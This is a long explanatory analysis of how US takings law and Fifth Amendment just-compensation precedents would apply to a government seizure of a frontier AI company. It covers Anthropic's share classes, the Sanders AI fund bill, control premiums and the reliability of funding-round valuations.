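# Just compensation for a frontier AI company: how a US court would put a price on uncertain AGI profits

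## What would the government owe if it took over an AI company?

The United States government can take private property for public use even if the owner doesn't want to sell. Governments have mostly used this power, known as eminent domain, to get land for roads, dams and military bases, but it also applies to other kinds of property. *Could the United States Seize Anthropic at a Discount?* (Porcaro, 2026) lists copyrights, patents and corporate stock among the things the government may seize. When the government acquires property for public use, which is called a taking, it must pay the owner "just compensation". The Fifth Amendment to the Constitution ends with this requirement, known as the Takings Clause: "nor shall private property be taken for public use, without just compensation".

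Courts normally measure that payment by fair market value, the price a willing buyer would pay a willing seller in cash when both are informed and neither is forced to deal. An appraiser can value a house by looking up what similar houses sold for. A frontier AI company (a developer of the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as OpenAI or Anthropic) has few equivalents, and much of its price reflects hope of profits from artificial general intelligence (AGI). Definitions of AGI vary, but it generally means an AI system able to do most or all of the intellectual work people do. No US court has priced such a company, so the rules have to come from older cases about land, ships and river locks.

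In Porcaro's simplest example, a company has 100 million shares, all of one class, trading at $2. The government takes every share at that price and gains control of the company for $200 million. The shareholders might still sue, arguing that anyone buying the whole company would have had to offer more than $2 a share. The government might argue for less, and Porcaro thinks it could perhaps gain control of Anthropic at a steep discount to the $1.4 trillion valuation at which the company hoped to go public.

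### The owner's loss is the measure

A government might value an AI company for reasons that no private buyer shares, such as gaining a military lead over a rival state. It would not owe the owners anything for that extra value. The usual authority for this rule is the US Supreme Court's *Boston Chamber of Commerce v. City of Boston* (1910), a dispute over land.

Boston laid out a public street across land owned by the Chamber of Commerce. A neighbouring wharf company had a permanent right to cross the land and keep it open to light and air, and a savings bank held a mortgage on it. Because the three together held every interest in the land, they asked for its value as if a single owner held it free of restrictions, which both sides agreed was $60,000. The city argued that it owed only $5,000. It said the land was worth little to the Chamber because nobody could build on it, and the wharf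 company had lost nothing because a street would not block its passage, light or air. Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes sided with the city, writing that the question is "what has the owner lost, not what has the taker gained".

If the government takes over an AI company whose shares would sell for $100 billion, it owes $100 billion, even if it expects $500 billion of military benefit from owning the company. It owes the same amount if it shuts the company down the next day and gains nothing.

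Holmes was applying the Fourteenth Amendment, which binds states and cities. Three years later, in United States v. Chandler-Dunbar, the US Supreme Court applied the same principle to the federal government under the Fifth Amendment. Owners of riverside land received its fair value, but nothing for their claims to the river's potential water power.

In the Boston ruling, Holmes also refused to value the plot as an undivided whole, because no single party held all the rights to it. Founders, employees and investors in an AI company often hold shares with different rights, and a court following Holmes would ask what each of them had lost. The comparison is loose, though, because the wharf company kept its rights after the city built the street, so the losses added up to much less than $60,000. If the government took all the shares of a company, no holder would keep anything, and the separate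 losses should come much closer to the value of the whole.

### Congress can take, but a court sets the price

Congress once tried to set the discount by statute, which led to Monongahela Navigation Co. v. United States (1893), still the leading case on who decides what compensation is just.

In 1836 Pennsylvania chartered a company to make the Monongahela River navigable and gave it a toll franchise, the right to charge boats for passage. Before the company improved the river, only small vessels used it, and only in some seasons. Between 1841 and 1884 the company built seven locks and dams, after which as much coal moved in a day as had once moved in a year. Congress prompted the last of these, Lock and Dam No. 7, by setting aside $25,000 in 1881 for works upstream on condition that the company commit to building it. The federal engineer in charge also wrote to urge the company on, and it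 finished the lock in 1884.

Four years later Congress decided to take the lock. In an act of August 1888, it directed the Secretary of War to offer the company no more than $161,733.13 and, if the company refused, to condemn the lock, which means to take it through a court proceeding. The act barred counting the company's franchise to collect tolls when calculating the payment. The company refused, and the trial judge, following the act, valued the lock and dam alone at $209,000.

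The judge also declined to hear the company's evidence about its earnings. Lock No. 7 brought in more than $2,800 a year in tolls, and the company said this would certainly grow much larger as coal mines opened nearby. It valued the lock at no less than $450,000, counting present and future tolls. That was $241,000 more than the judge's figure, or about 86 years of tolls at $2,800. The company mostly wanted payment for growth that had not happened yet, so the case is more relevant to valuing an AI company than its subject suggests.

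The US Supreme Court reversed. Justice David Brewer wrote that Congress may decide what property the public needs, but that compensation is "a judicial, and not a legislative, question". Courts therefore decide both the amount and the rule for calculating it. The owner must receive a "full and perfect equivalent" for the property. A lock's value depends more on what it earns than on what it cost to build, so the compensation had to account for the tolls. Brewer also found it odd for the government to exclude the tolls from the price when it could collect the same tolls once it owned the lock.

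The government had relied on an earlier case in which Congress forced changes to a half-built bridge over the Ohio River and paid nothing. Brewer distinguished that case because Congress had from the start reserved the right to withdraw its permission, and because it had taken nothing for itself. What a government owes for restricting an AI company may therefore be very different from what it owes for taking one over.

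If Congress seized a frontier AI company and told the courts to ignore its expected profits, the instruction would very probably fail for the same reason the toll proviso did. The shareholders might still not get a high price. In Monongahela, the Court ordered a new trial without endorsing the $450,000 or deciding how much of the hoped-for coal traffic to count. Judges have their own rules about speculative profits and could reach a low figure under those rules, even without an instruction from Congress.

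### Who wants to take what in 2026

In June 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders introduced the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*. The bill covers any company with more than $200 million a year in receipts from AI models, data centres, chips or advanced robotics. Each company would have to issue new shares to the Treasury until the Treasury held half of its equity, and a public commission would vote those shares and fill board seats. In Porcaro's example, a company worth $200 million has 100 million shares and issues another 100 million to the Treasury. The company receives no money for them, so each share falls from $2 to $1 and the existing owners lose $100 million.

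The bill calls this an excise tax and pays the owners nothing. It includes rules for valuing shares that have no market price (by the latest transaction, an appraisal, or another reasonable method), but only to calculate how much the new fund can pay the public each year. If share values fell, the companies would bear the losses, not the federal government, according to *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, an announcement from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders. Sanders argues that AI rests on the collective knowledge of humanity, so the public should own part of what comes of it.

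Sanders's plan has an academic source. Avi-Yonah's *Should the Government Control the Major AI Firms?* describes a proposal by the law professors Jeremy Bearer-Friend and Sarah Polcz for a tax payable in stock, which they favor partly because the government would get the shares free. In June, CPA Practice Advisor wrote in *Sovereign Wealth Fund Tax on AI Companies Unveiled by Sanders* that the bill was unlikely to become law while Republicans controlled Congress.

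The law professor Ilya Somin argues in Reason's *Bernie Sanders' Dangerous and Unconstitutional Plan to Expropriate AI Firms* that Sanders's plan to take half of the companies' stock is an uncompensated taking. Stock is private property, and taking only part of someone's property is still a taking. The Supreme Court once found a taking when New York made a building's owner give up a small part of the roof for a cable box. Somin argues that if calling a seizure a tax were enough to avoid compensation, the government could take a house and call it a tax payable in land. He also responds to the complaint that AI companies used people's work without permission, saying the remedy is for those people to sue, since they would get nothing from a federal seizure.

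The counterargument is that taxes do not normally require compensation, and Somin concedes that the line between a tax and a taking can be fuzzy. Avi-Yonah cites the economist Dean Baker, who has argued that the 21% corporate tax already makes the government something like a partner in every company, so it might as well hold shares. But Baker wanted shares to replace the corporate tax, whereas the Sanders bill would take a 50% stake and leave that tax in place. It would also take votes and board seats, which an ordinary tax does not. Somin has the stronger argument, though no court has ruled on a tax of this kind. If he is right, the plan would defeat its own financial purpose, because the Treasury would owe roughly what the shares are worth, or about $7 trillion for a $7 trillion fund.

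President Donald Trump has talked about smaller stakes and has not named a price. On 5 June 2026, he said the government might take direct stakes in companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Elon Musk's xAI (Lichtenberg, 2026, *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie it might be time*). In an interview that TIME (2026) published on 1 October, he ruled out nationalizing the leading labs. Asked why the government did not take shares in them, as it had in the chipmaker Intel, he answered, "I might. Maybe I could do that" (Stan, 2026, *Trump says the US might take a stake in OpenAI and Anthropic*).

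It is unclear how the government would acquire such shares, as ArcaMax noted in June. It could buy them at a negotiated price, or the companies could donate them to the government. *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government* (Moon, 2026) cites a Financial Times report that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, was floating a 5% contribution from each leading AI company. Stan adds that Anthropic and the administration have denied discussing a stake in Anthropic. The government owes nothing for a true gift, because a gift is not a taking. The law is less clear on a "gift" made under threat of regulation. Somin thinks such deals are open to several legal objections, but finds them "less obviously unconstitutional" than confiscation.

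A third proposal comes from the security expert Bruce Schneier and Nathan E. Sanders (not the senator). *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* (Schneier and Sanders, 2026) calls for the government to step in only if investors decide that the two companies will never pay off. The government would then turn their research into national laboratories and run their computing like a public utility. Schneier and Sanders want no "golden parachute" for executives or investors, and they propose no sum for compensation. They may not need to, because if the market had given up on the companies, their fair market value would be low and the Constitution would require little more than that. The government would still owe that amount, and the owners would surely argue that talk of nationalization had helped to drive the price down.

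### What the two sides would argue about

Some leading AI developers have no market price. OpenAI is still private, although Schneier and Sanders report that both it and Anthropic filed in June to sell shares to the public. Anthropic is further along, having begun marketing its shares to investors in the week of 10 November, according to Porcaro. Other developers are part of larger companies. Google DeepMind belongs to Alphabet, Meta runs its own AI operation, and xAI is now part of the rocket company SpaceX, which listed its shares in 2026. An AI unit without its own shares has no market price, even if its parent company does. The Sanders bill deals with this by ordering such companies to split off their AI businesses within 90 days, and a court would have to value the AI business separately from the rest of the company.

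Before setting a price, a court would need to establish whether the government had taken the company's assets (its buildings, chips and models), all of its shares, or just enough shares to control it. The two sides would then propose different prices based on private funding rounds, the target price in a share offering, or a few weeks of public trading, and they would disagree about how reliable each source was.

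Most of the money, though, probably depends on how the court values the prospect of AGI. Schneier and Sanders describe the race towards AGI as the main story the companies tell investors. Shareholders would argue that informed buyers were already paying for that prospect, so losing it is a real loss. The government would argue that the Constitution does not require taxpayers to pay full price for profits that may never come. The Monongahela company faced a similar problem with unopened coal mines, but it had a working lock and a record of tolls on which to base an estimate.

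The last large dispute is over how to treat the government's own effect on the price. A federal AI programme could push a company's shares up before a taking, while a president's talk of government stakes, or a bill to take half the stock, could push them down. Under the Supreme Court's rule in United States v. Miller (1943), the government doesn't have to pay an owner for some of the value that its own project creates. The owners would want the court to disregard any loss in value that the government caused as well.

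## What exactly is being priced: the assets, all the shares, or only the shares that carry control?

The government would pay the company if it took assets such as computers, patents and contracts, and would pay the shareholders if it took their shares. On 18 November, Anthropic (2026) priced its initial public offering at $83 a share, which valued the company at about $1.5 trillion, according to Dina (2026), in *Anthropic IPO prices at $83 a share, above range, at about $1.5tn*. If a few shares carried most of the votes in a company of that size and the government took only those, it might pay over a trillion dollars less than for the whole company.

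### Taking the assets

An AI company's most valuable assets include its model weights, the billions of numbers that are set during training and that the model needs to run. Suppose Congress authorized the government to take the weights, along with the company's computers and offices. The owners would want payment for each item and also for going-concern value, which is what an operating business is worth beyond the sum of its separate assets. Two Supreme Court cases point in opposite directions on whether the government would owe them that extra amount.

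The first began in 1917, when the president declared that the Army needed a large tract of Maryland for testing weapons. The tract, now the Aberdeen Proving Ground, included 440 acres on which a family business grew and canned a special grade of corn. The proving ground also took the other available land that suited this corn, so the owners could not start again elsewhere. The president set compensation at $76,000 for the land and its improvements, and nothing for the business. The owners accepted the money, then sued in 1921 for another $100,000. They had some reason to expect it, because a War Department representative had publicly promised that the government would pay for every loss the proving ground caused.

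In Mitchell v. United States (1925), the Supreme Court refused to compensate landowners for a business that was destroyed when the government took their land. Justice Louis Brandeis agreed that the price of land should reflect its fitness for a particular business, and assumed that the $76,000 paid to the owners did so. But the government had not taken the business or meant to take it, so its destruction was "an unintended incident of the taking of land". Lawyers call such losses consequential damages, and the Fifth Amendment does not cover them. Brandeis added that Congress had authorized the president to take land and what stood on it, but not businesses, and had not promised to pay for lost businesses, as some states had.

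The case that supports the owners is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Kimball Laundry Co. v. United States* (1949). In November 1942 the Army took over the company's plant in Omaha, Nebraska, to do laundry for its personnel, and kept it until March 1946. Most of the 180 employees stayed on, as did one of the three brothers who were the main shareholders. The company had no other plant, so it stopped serving its regular customers. A jury awarded rent of $70,000 a year, plus about $45,800 for damage to the plant and machinery. The trial judge would not let the jury consider the loss of the company's "trade routes", meaning its customer lists and its hold on those customers. An appeals court agreed, reasoning that the Army had not taken the customers and had no use for them.

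The Supreme Court reversed by five votes to four. Justice Felix Frankfurter began with the principle that the Fifth Amendment covers only value that can pass from one owner to another, which excludes both an owner's sentimental attachment and the taker's special gain. Customer loyalty can pass this test because a buyer pays for it, as for a machine, based on a forecast of future demand. Frankfurter admitted that the forecast is less certain for loyalty, because people are more likely to keep wanting clean laundry than to keep using one particular laundry.

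He then explained why the corn canners had received nothing. When the government takes only premises, he wrote, the owner usually keeps the business and can move it. The government has no more reason to pay for that business than a private buyer would without the seller's promise not to compete. But governments that took over water companies in order to run them had to pay for going-concern value. The Omaha laundry's case was closer to the water companies' because the Army held the plant from year to year. The company could not sell its customer base for a few years and then get it back, and if it had acquired a second plant, it would have been left with two when the Army went home. It therefore lost its customers' business for as long as the Army stayed, whether or not the Army wanted those customers.

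*Kimball* is a fairly fragile precedent. Justice Wiley Rutledge, whose vote completed the majority, wrote separately that he would not endorse theoretical rules for measuring such losses. Frankfurter also left *Mitchell* in place for cases where the government takes premises permanently. Justice William O. Douglas, writing for the four dissenters, thought the Army would have owed nothing for the trade routes if it had kept the plant permanently.

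If the government took one of Anthropic's data centres to run its own software, it would be in much the same position as the Army when it took the canners' land at Aberdeen. The company would keep its models, staff and customers, and could look for computing elsewhere. If there were none to rent, the company would probably have to bear that loss itself, as the canners did when corn land was scarce. If the government took the model weights, the computers and the customer contracts, and kept the service running, it would be much more like a city taking over a waterworks, and should have to pay for the whole business.

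The outcome is less clear if the government took the weights and closed the service to the public. The Army did much the same to the laundry, and the majority's reasoning suggests that the owners should still receive going-concern value, because the business would be the government's to use or waste. The government would cite *Mitchell* and argue that it had wanted only the technology, not the customers. That argument seems weak, because a cannery can in principle move to other land, while an AI company cannot serve anybody without its models. Congress could also strengthen the owners' claim by wording the act to authorize the takeover of a business, or weaken it by listing only equipment and software.

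The government might also copy the weights and leave the company with a working set. The Supreme Court accepted in Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto (1984) that a trade secret can be property, and that it can lose most of its value to its owner when others learn it. If the government kept its copy secret and used it only for its own work, the company would lose little except the government as a customer, but the loss could be enormous if the government gave the copy to a rival.

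### How a court might measure a going concern

Frankfurter suggested several ways to measure going-concern value but did not insist on any. One was to ask whether the business earned more than its physical property alone would justify. The laundry had earned an average of $39,375 a year before the Army arrived. It valued its plant at about $650,000, so its return was 6%, and the government said a return that ordinary meant the business had no going-concern value. But the government's own experts had valued the plant at only $455,000 and $433,500, which made the return about 9%.

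Suppose 6% was a fair annual return on the physical property, valued at $455,000. The property would then account for $27,300 of the yearly income, and the remaining $12,075 would have come from something else. A buyer who expected this extra income to last ten years would pay somewhat less than $120,750 for it, because the money would arrive slowly and might not arrive at all. If the government argues for a lower value for the physical property, the owners can attribute more of the income to the business.

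An AI company without profits could still seek compensation for its intangible value. Frankfurter noted that even a business that loses money can have loyal customers whom a buyer would value, and that its gross income may be a better guide than its net income. But the burden of proof is heavier than for land, because courts assume that land is worth something, while the owner of an intangible has to show with "solid evidence" that it has any value at all.

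A court would also have to make sure the total didn't count the same income twice, however the parts were labeled. If an appraiser valued a model's weights by the subscription income they brought in, that figure would already include much of the business's value, and adding going-concern value would count the same income again.

### Staff who may quit

The government cannot take the employees, because they do not belong to the company and could resign the day after the takeover. The blogger jhallard, who spent a few years on the technical side of an AI lab, argues in *Can You Nationalize a Frontier AI Lab?* that a handful of researchers can make the difference between leading the field and sitting in the middle of it. Many are already rich, and California law lets them move freely to a competitor. In jhallard's hypothetical, the government forces its demands on Anthropic, three or four important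 people leave within a month, others follow, and the government ends up controlling a company that is no longer at the frontier.

jhallard also treats any single model as a wasting asset, which rivals overtake within a quarter. If that is right, most of a lab's value lies in its ability to make the next model, and the weights alone would fetch much less than the company. Frankfurter described good management in similar terms. It has a momentum that a buyer may pay for, but the momentum runs down unless the new managers add effort of their own.

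Suppose a lab is worth $100 billion if its key researchers stay and $40 billion if they leave. How much should a court deduct for the possibility that they leave?

| Who owns the lab | Chance that the researchers leave | Expected value |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The present owners | 5% | $97 billion |
| An ordinary private buyer | 20% | $88 billion |
| The government | 70% | $58 billion |

On Frankfurter's reasoning, the owners should get $88 billion, the price an informed private buyer would pay after allowing for ordinary staff departures. They would like $97 billion, but $9 billion of that depends on the researchers' loyalty to them, which no sale could transfer. The government would like to pay only $58 billion, the value it expects to get. But courts measure the owner's loss rather than the taker's gain, and a taker should not get a discount because people dislike working for it.

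This extends *Kimball* beyond what the Court decided, and the case offers little practical guidance because most of the laundry's workers stayed. The government could fairly object to paying for know-how that employees could legally take to a competitor at any time, but the $88 billion already reflects that risk because a private buyer would face it too. A court would still have to find the percentages, and the two sides' experts would probably disagree widely about them.

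### Taking all the shares

The government would avoid much of this argument by taking every share in the company. A share is a claim on the whole business, so its price already includes whatever investors think the customers, the staff and the next model are worth. Investors also trade shares without changing who runs the lab, so the $97 billion in the example is a better guide to their loss than the $88 billion.

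A company's debts stay with it when its shares are sold. If a company's business is worth $100 billion and the company owes lenders $30 billion, its shares should be worth about $70 billion. The government could pay the shareholders that sum and own a company that still owed $30 billion. If it instead bought the business from the company for $100 billion, the company would repay its lenders and the shareholders would divide the remaining $70 billion. In this simple case, the shareholders receive the same amount either way.

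Long contracts can make taking the assets different from taking the shares. AI companies promise years in advance to buy computing power, and *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) puts Anthropic's commitments at roughly $800 billion. If the government took the shares, it would acquire a company still bound by those contracts, and the share price would already reflect them. If it took only the models and the computers, the old company might have to keep paying for capacity it could no longer use. The government would call that a consequential loss, as in *Mitchell*, and the shareholders could lose most of their compensation to the company's suppliers.

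Suppliers might also recover little or nothing. In Omnia Commercial Co. v. United States (1923), a company had a contract to buy steel at a good price, which became worthless when the government requisitioned the steelmaker's output. The Supreme Court held that the government had taken the steel and not the contract, so it owed the buyer nothing. A cloud company that lost its best customer in a takeover would face the same argument.

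The shareholders would mainly complain that they were owed a control premium, the amount above the market price that a buyer usually has to pay for a whole listed company. A 20% premium on Anthropic's offering price would be $16.60 a share, or about $300 billion in total. The government would answer that each investor held a small stake with no power over the company, and so lost only the market price of that stake.

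Part of a takeover premium comes from value that the law normally leaves out. Some of it persuades owners who value their shares above the market price, and Justice Frankfurter regarded the loss of value based on an owner's unusual attachment to property as a burden of citizenship. Some of it reflects savings that only one buyer could make. The rest is the value of being able to run the company differently. Any capable buyer could acquire that value, and shareholders have a reasonable claim to it. In a voluntary sale of Anthropic, the premium would presumably go to the shares that carry economic rights, even though their holders do not control the company.

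Still, they would have to prove it. Very few companies could afford $1.5 trillion, and competition authorities might stop those that could. Without a plausible buyer, a court has little reason to assume that anyone would have paid more than the market price.

### Taking only the shares that carry control

The government might try to avoid paying $1.5 trillion by taking only enough shares to control the company. In Porcaro's example of a $200 million company, it needs only 51% of the shares to choose the board, and those cost $102 million. At many technology companies, a much smaller stake can carry control. Porcaro notes that Mark Zuckerberg owns about 13% of Meta's stock but has 61% of its votes, and that a nonprofit with 26% of OpenAI's stock can appoint its entire board.

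Anthropic has gone further and put control into two shares that carry no right to profits. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which it filed with regulators before selling shares to the public, sets out five classes of shares.

| Class | Main holders | Votes | Economic rights |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | Public investors and the founders, among others | One per share | Yes |
| N | Business partners such as Amazon and Google | None, except where the law requires them | Yes |
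| T (one share) | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes a majority of the directors | No |
| F (one share) | A company belonging to the seven co-founders | 50.1% on general matters, including the election of the other directors | No |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Certain limited matters | No |

Anthropic created the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of trustees with no financial interest in the company, to keep the company to its public mission. The two special shares carry different powers, and Popular AI's *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (2026) warns against adding these together as if they were percentages of one vote. The trust picks most of the board but has no authority over strategy or daily management. The founders' share controls almost everything else that goes to a shareholder vote, and new issues of stock cannot dilute it. Lichtenberg's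 *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (2026) quotes Anthropic telling investors that holders of Class A shares "generally will not be able to affect the outcome of any matter".

Porcaro suggests that the government could seize only the Class T and Class F shares. It would then choose all the directors and win every general vote, while leaving the $1.5 trillion of economic shares with their owners. His steep discount comes from this approach, although he doubts that compensation for the two shares would be zero, since control of Anthropic must be worth something. He accepts that the approach would be novel, that a court might be suspicious of it, and that shareholders would sue and engineers would leave.

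The powers might not survive the seizure. According to Lichtenberg, the Class F share ends once the founders' joint company has had fewer than three founders for 90 days. If that condition still applied after the government took the share, five of the seven founders could cancel the government's majority by leaving. The Class T share has no expiry date, but Mowshowitz reads the S-1 as letting the founders and employees together overrule the trust, so relying on that share alone would be risky for the government. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), which covers the structure before the public offering, found no way for shareholders to convert the Class T share into ordinary stock without the trust's consent. loops presumed that the trust agreement, which is not public, gives a large majority of shareholders some way to dissolve the trust.

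### What control is worth by itself

A court would have to ask what a willing buyer would pay for two shares that will never receive a dividend. Market prices are only a rough guide. Porcaro mentions that Alphabet's non-voting shares trade at a slight discount to its voting ones. But a small investor's vote at Alphabet decides nothing, so the discount is weak evidence of the price of real control.

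Economists have tried to measure that price more directly. In a 2004 study of 393 sales of controlling stakes in 39 countries, Alexander Dyck and Luigi Zingales compared what the buyer paid per share with the market price just after the announcement. They estimated that control was worth 14% of a company's equity on average, with country averages ranging from −4% to 65%. In 2003, Tatiana Nenova estimated the value of control from the price gap between share classes at 661 companies in 18 countries. Her estimate for the United States was about 2% of a company's market value. Both studies found that control was worth less where the law protected other shareholders well.

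At Anthropic's offering price, 2% would be $30 billion and 14% would be $210 billion. These figures give at best a rough sense of scale, because the controlling shareholders in both studies generally owned a share of the profits as well, while a buyer of Classes T and F would have to benefit in some other way. A cloud company might steer Anthropic's computing contracts to itself, or a rival might slow Anthropic's research. Those opportunities could be very valuable, but exploiting them could breach duties that a controlling shareholder owes to the others, and a court would be unlikely to count the resulting profits.

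The present holders' losses may be smaller still. The trustees have no financial interest in the company, so the trust would lose influence over the company's mission rather than income. That loss would be serious, but such influence is close to the kind of value that Frankfurter excluded because it cannot pass to another owner. Porcaro is probably right on the narrow point that the government would owe a small fraction of $1.5 trillion for the two shares.

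### The shareholders left behind

The other shareholders would lose more than the shares taken are worth. If investors expected a government-controlled board to put national security ahead of profit, and Anthropic's value fell by 20%, the holders of Classes A and N would lose about $300 billion, even though the government had not taken their shares.

In land cases, an owner who loses part of a property can often claim severance damages, payment for harm to the part they keep. Suppose a farmer has 100 acres worth $1 million and the government takes 20 of them for a road. The land taken may be worth $200,000. If the road also cuts the value of the other 80 acres from $800,000 to $600,000, the farmer should receive $400,000 in total.

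If courts applied this rule to shares as well as land, the cheaper version of Porcaro's first example would cost more. Suppose the government took 51 of every 100 shares from each investor, and its control then halved the share price from $2 to $1. For every 100 shares, an investor would lose $102 on the shares taken and $49 on the shares kept. Compensating both losses would raise the total bill from $102 million to $151 million.

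Anthropic's public shareholders would have more trouble, because severance damages go to an owner who has lost something and kept something related to it, and they would have lost no shares. In Campbell v. United States (1924), the government took a small piece of a man's land for a nitrate plant, along with land from his neighbours. The Supreme Court allowed him damages for the effect of losing his own piece on the rest of his land, but not for the harm the plant on his neighbours' land would do to it. A Class A shareholder resembles a nearby landowner who lost no land.

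The founders have a stronger claim. Lichtenberg reports that each owns about 240 million Class A shares, worth about $20 billion at the offering price, so a 20% fall would cost each of them $4 billion. They could argue that the government had taken the controlling part of their investment and damaged the rest. The government would reply that a separate company owned the Class F share and that the founders personally had lost nothing. Even if the founders won, their win would not help public investors.

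Public shareholders could instead argue that the government had really taken the business. They would quote a passage from *United States v. General Motors*, which Frankfurter repeated in *Kimball*, objecting to a government that "chops" an owner's interest "into bits" and pays only for the pieces it wants. The quotation fits imperfectly because the government in *General Motors* had carved up one tenant's lease, whereas Anthropic itself separated control from profit, and its investors bought shares knowing that they would have almost no say. Porcaro adds that Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, whose directors may sometimes put its public purpose ahead of shareholders' returns. Anthropic also warned investors that the trust might act against their financial interests.

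*Kimball* gives shareholders more support. The Army had formally taken only a building and its machines, but the U.S. Supreme Court looked at the practical result and made the government pay for the customers too, though it had not asked for them. Much would therefore depend on how the government used its control. If the new board kept selling Anthropic's services and reinvesting the income, shareholders would struggle to show that they had lost anything except a management they preferred. If the board closed the service, or gave most of the company's computing to the military for nothing, shareholders could reasonably argue that the government had taken the use of the business. Investors would probably have to bring that claim on the company's behalf, since a government-appointed board would be unlikely to sue the government.

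In *Mitchell*, Brandeis held that an official who takes property without authority from Congress does not create a right to compensation under the Tucker Act, the statute that lets owners sue the United States for money. If Congress authorized the seizure of two shares and nothing else, the government might argue that it could not owe money for a business it had no power to take. But this would be dangerous for the government, because it would amount to admitting that its use of the business was unlawful, and shareholders could ask a court to stop it.

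## How far can a court trust a funding round or a new share price?

Whichever part of an AI company the government took, someone would have to estimate what the whole company was worth. Both sides would probably start from the price at which investors last bought its shares. For OpenAI, that price comes from a private funding round in which investors bought about 1% of the company, and for Anthropic, from a public offering of about 5%. Both headline valuations rest on the assumption that every other share is worth as much as the few that investors bought.

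### Where the headline number comes from

In a funding round, a company creates new shares and sells them to investors. The post-money valuation is the price of the newest share multiplied by the total number of shares. If a company with 90 shares sells 10 more at $10 each, its post-money valuation is $1,000, although investors paid only $100 in that round. Its pre-money valuation, which leaves out the new money, is $900.

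News reports often mix pre-money and post-money valuations. *OpenAI eyes a private round at a $1.5tn valuation* (Dina, 2026) put OpenAI's previous valuation at $730 billion. EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s Ongoing Raise Carries a Valuation Nearly 50% Above March* (2026) reported that OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, described the new $1.25 trillion valuation as almost one and a half times the one from March. But $1.25 trillion is 1.7 times $730 billion, probably because $730 billion was the pre-money figure. Adding the $122 billion OpenAI raised in March gives a post-money valuation of $852 billion, and $1.25 trillion is 1.47 times that. A court that compared a pre-money figure with a post-money one would count investors' own cash as growth in the business.

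### OpenAI's $1.25 trillion round

In September 2026, investors proposed to invest in OpenAI at a valuation of $1.2 trillion, while the company thought it was worth at least $1.5 trillion, according to Dina's *OpenAI funding round valuation cut to $1.25tn as UAE and Coatue lead* (2026). OpenAI then set out to raise $30 billion, and EconoTimes' *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (2026) gives the minimum valuation it wanted as $1.4 trillion. Demand fell short, and by 25 October the company had cut its target valuation to $1.25 trillion, Dina reports. It later cut the amount it wanted to raise to $20 billion.

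Reports disagree about how much money OpenAI has received in this round, but the better figure is $11 billion, or 0.9% of the $1.25 trillion valuation. Reuters (2026), in *OpenAI gets $11 billion funding at $1.25 trillion valuation, source says*, got that figure from a source familiar with the deal. Bloomberg reported the same sum and said investors wired the money on 6 November, according to Deutscher (2026), in *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation*. The Financial Times still put the total at about $11 billion on 1 December, according to Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI Struggles to Close $20 Billion Funding Round as Investors Balk*. The $15 billion figure in 24/7 Wall St.'s *OpenAI Raises $15 Billion at a $1.25 Trillion Valuation* (2026) comes from a social media post of 12 November that credits CNBC.

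A small sale can still be good evidence of fair market value if both sides were willing and informed. OpenAI seems to have been a willing seller. According to Dina (2026), in *OpenAI bosses shrug off Anthropic's IPO*, Friar said the round was unplanned and began when investors contacted the company after a news report wrongly claimed it was raising money.

The buyers are more of a problem. A financial adviser told the Financial Times that none of their wealthy clients wanted to invest, and that there had been "lots of arm twisting" with existing investors. An existing investor may accept a high price because it raises the reported value of the shares it already owns. Suppose a fund holds OpenAI shares that it values at $20 billion, and it buys $1 billion more at a price 20% above what it thinks they are worth. It would lose about $170 million on the purchase, but if the new price let it mark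 up its old shares by 10%, it would report a gain of $2 billion on them.

Suppliers may also overpay for shares, because part of what they pay is for winning a customer. Nvidia, which sells AI chips, and Amazon, which rents out computing power, took part in OpenAI's March round. If a supplier invests $10 billion, gets the money back as orders, and makes a 50% profit on them, it earns $5 billion that an ordinary shareholder would not.

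The buyers may also have been poorly informed. *OpenAI Is Hitting Serious Financial Trouble* (Landymore, 2026) reports that investors have complained that OpenAI's finances are opaque. In September the company told them that its annualized revenue (recent revenue scaled up to a full year) was $50 billion, nearly $20 billion less than the figure it had given them a month before. But OpenAI gave investors the lower figure before it cut its target price, so those who paid in November at least knew about the correction.

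A court would probably give little weight to the other numbers from September. In Sharp v. United States (1903), the Supreme Court upheld a trial judge who had refused to hear evidence of offers to buy the owner's land. Such offers are easy to make and may not be binding. The same reasoning would apply to the $1.2 trillion proposal, and even more to the $1.5 trillion OpenAI hoped for, which was only an asking price.

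The government's best argument is that OpenAI could not sell as many shares as it wanted at this price. It sought $20 billion but found buyers for only $11 billion, even after extending the deadline. That is less than 1% of the company at a $1.25 trillion valuation, so a larger sale would presumably have needed a lower price. Two investors told the Financial Times that OpenAI might have to list its shares below that valuation unless sentiment improved. In an opinion piece, *The Anthropic IPO turned AI into a two-horse race*, Pejic (2026) expects a public valuation far below $1.25 trillion but gives no figure. I would treat $1.25 trillion as closer to the top of the plausible range than to the middle.

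### The newest shares may be better than the rest

Investors in private companies usually buy preferred shares, which carry rights that ordinary shares lack. The most common is a liquidation preference, the right to be paid back before other shareholders when a company is sold or wound up. This makes the newest share worth more than an ordinary one, so multiplying its price by the total number of shares overstates the company's value.

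Suppose a company has 100 shares, 10 of them new preferred shares that investors bought for $10 each. The headline value is $1,000. The company is equally likely to end up worth $1,000 or $100.

| Outcome | Whole company | 10 preferred shares | 90 ordinary shares |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Success | $1,000 | $100 | $900 |
| Failure | $100 | $100 | $0 |
| Average | $550 | $100 | $450 |

The new investors get their $100 back either way, so $10 a share is a fair price for them, ignoring interest. But the whole company is worth $550, and an ordinary share is worth $5. If the government took the company and paid $1,000, it would overpay by 82%.

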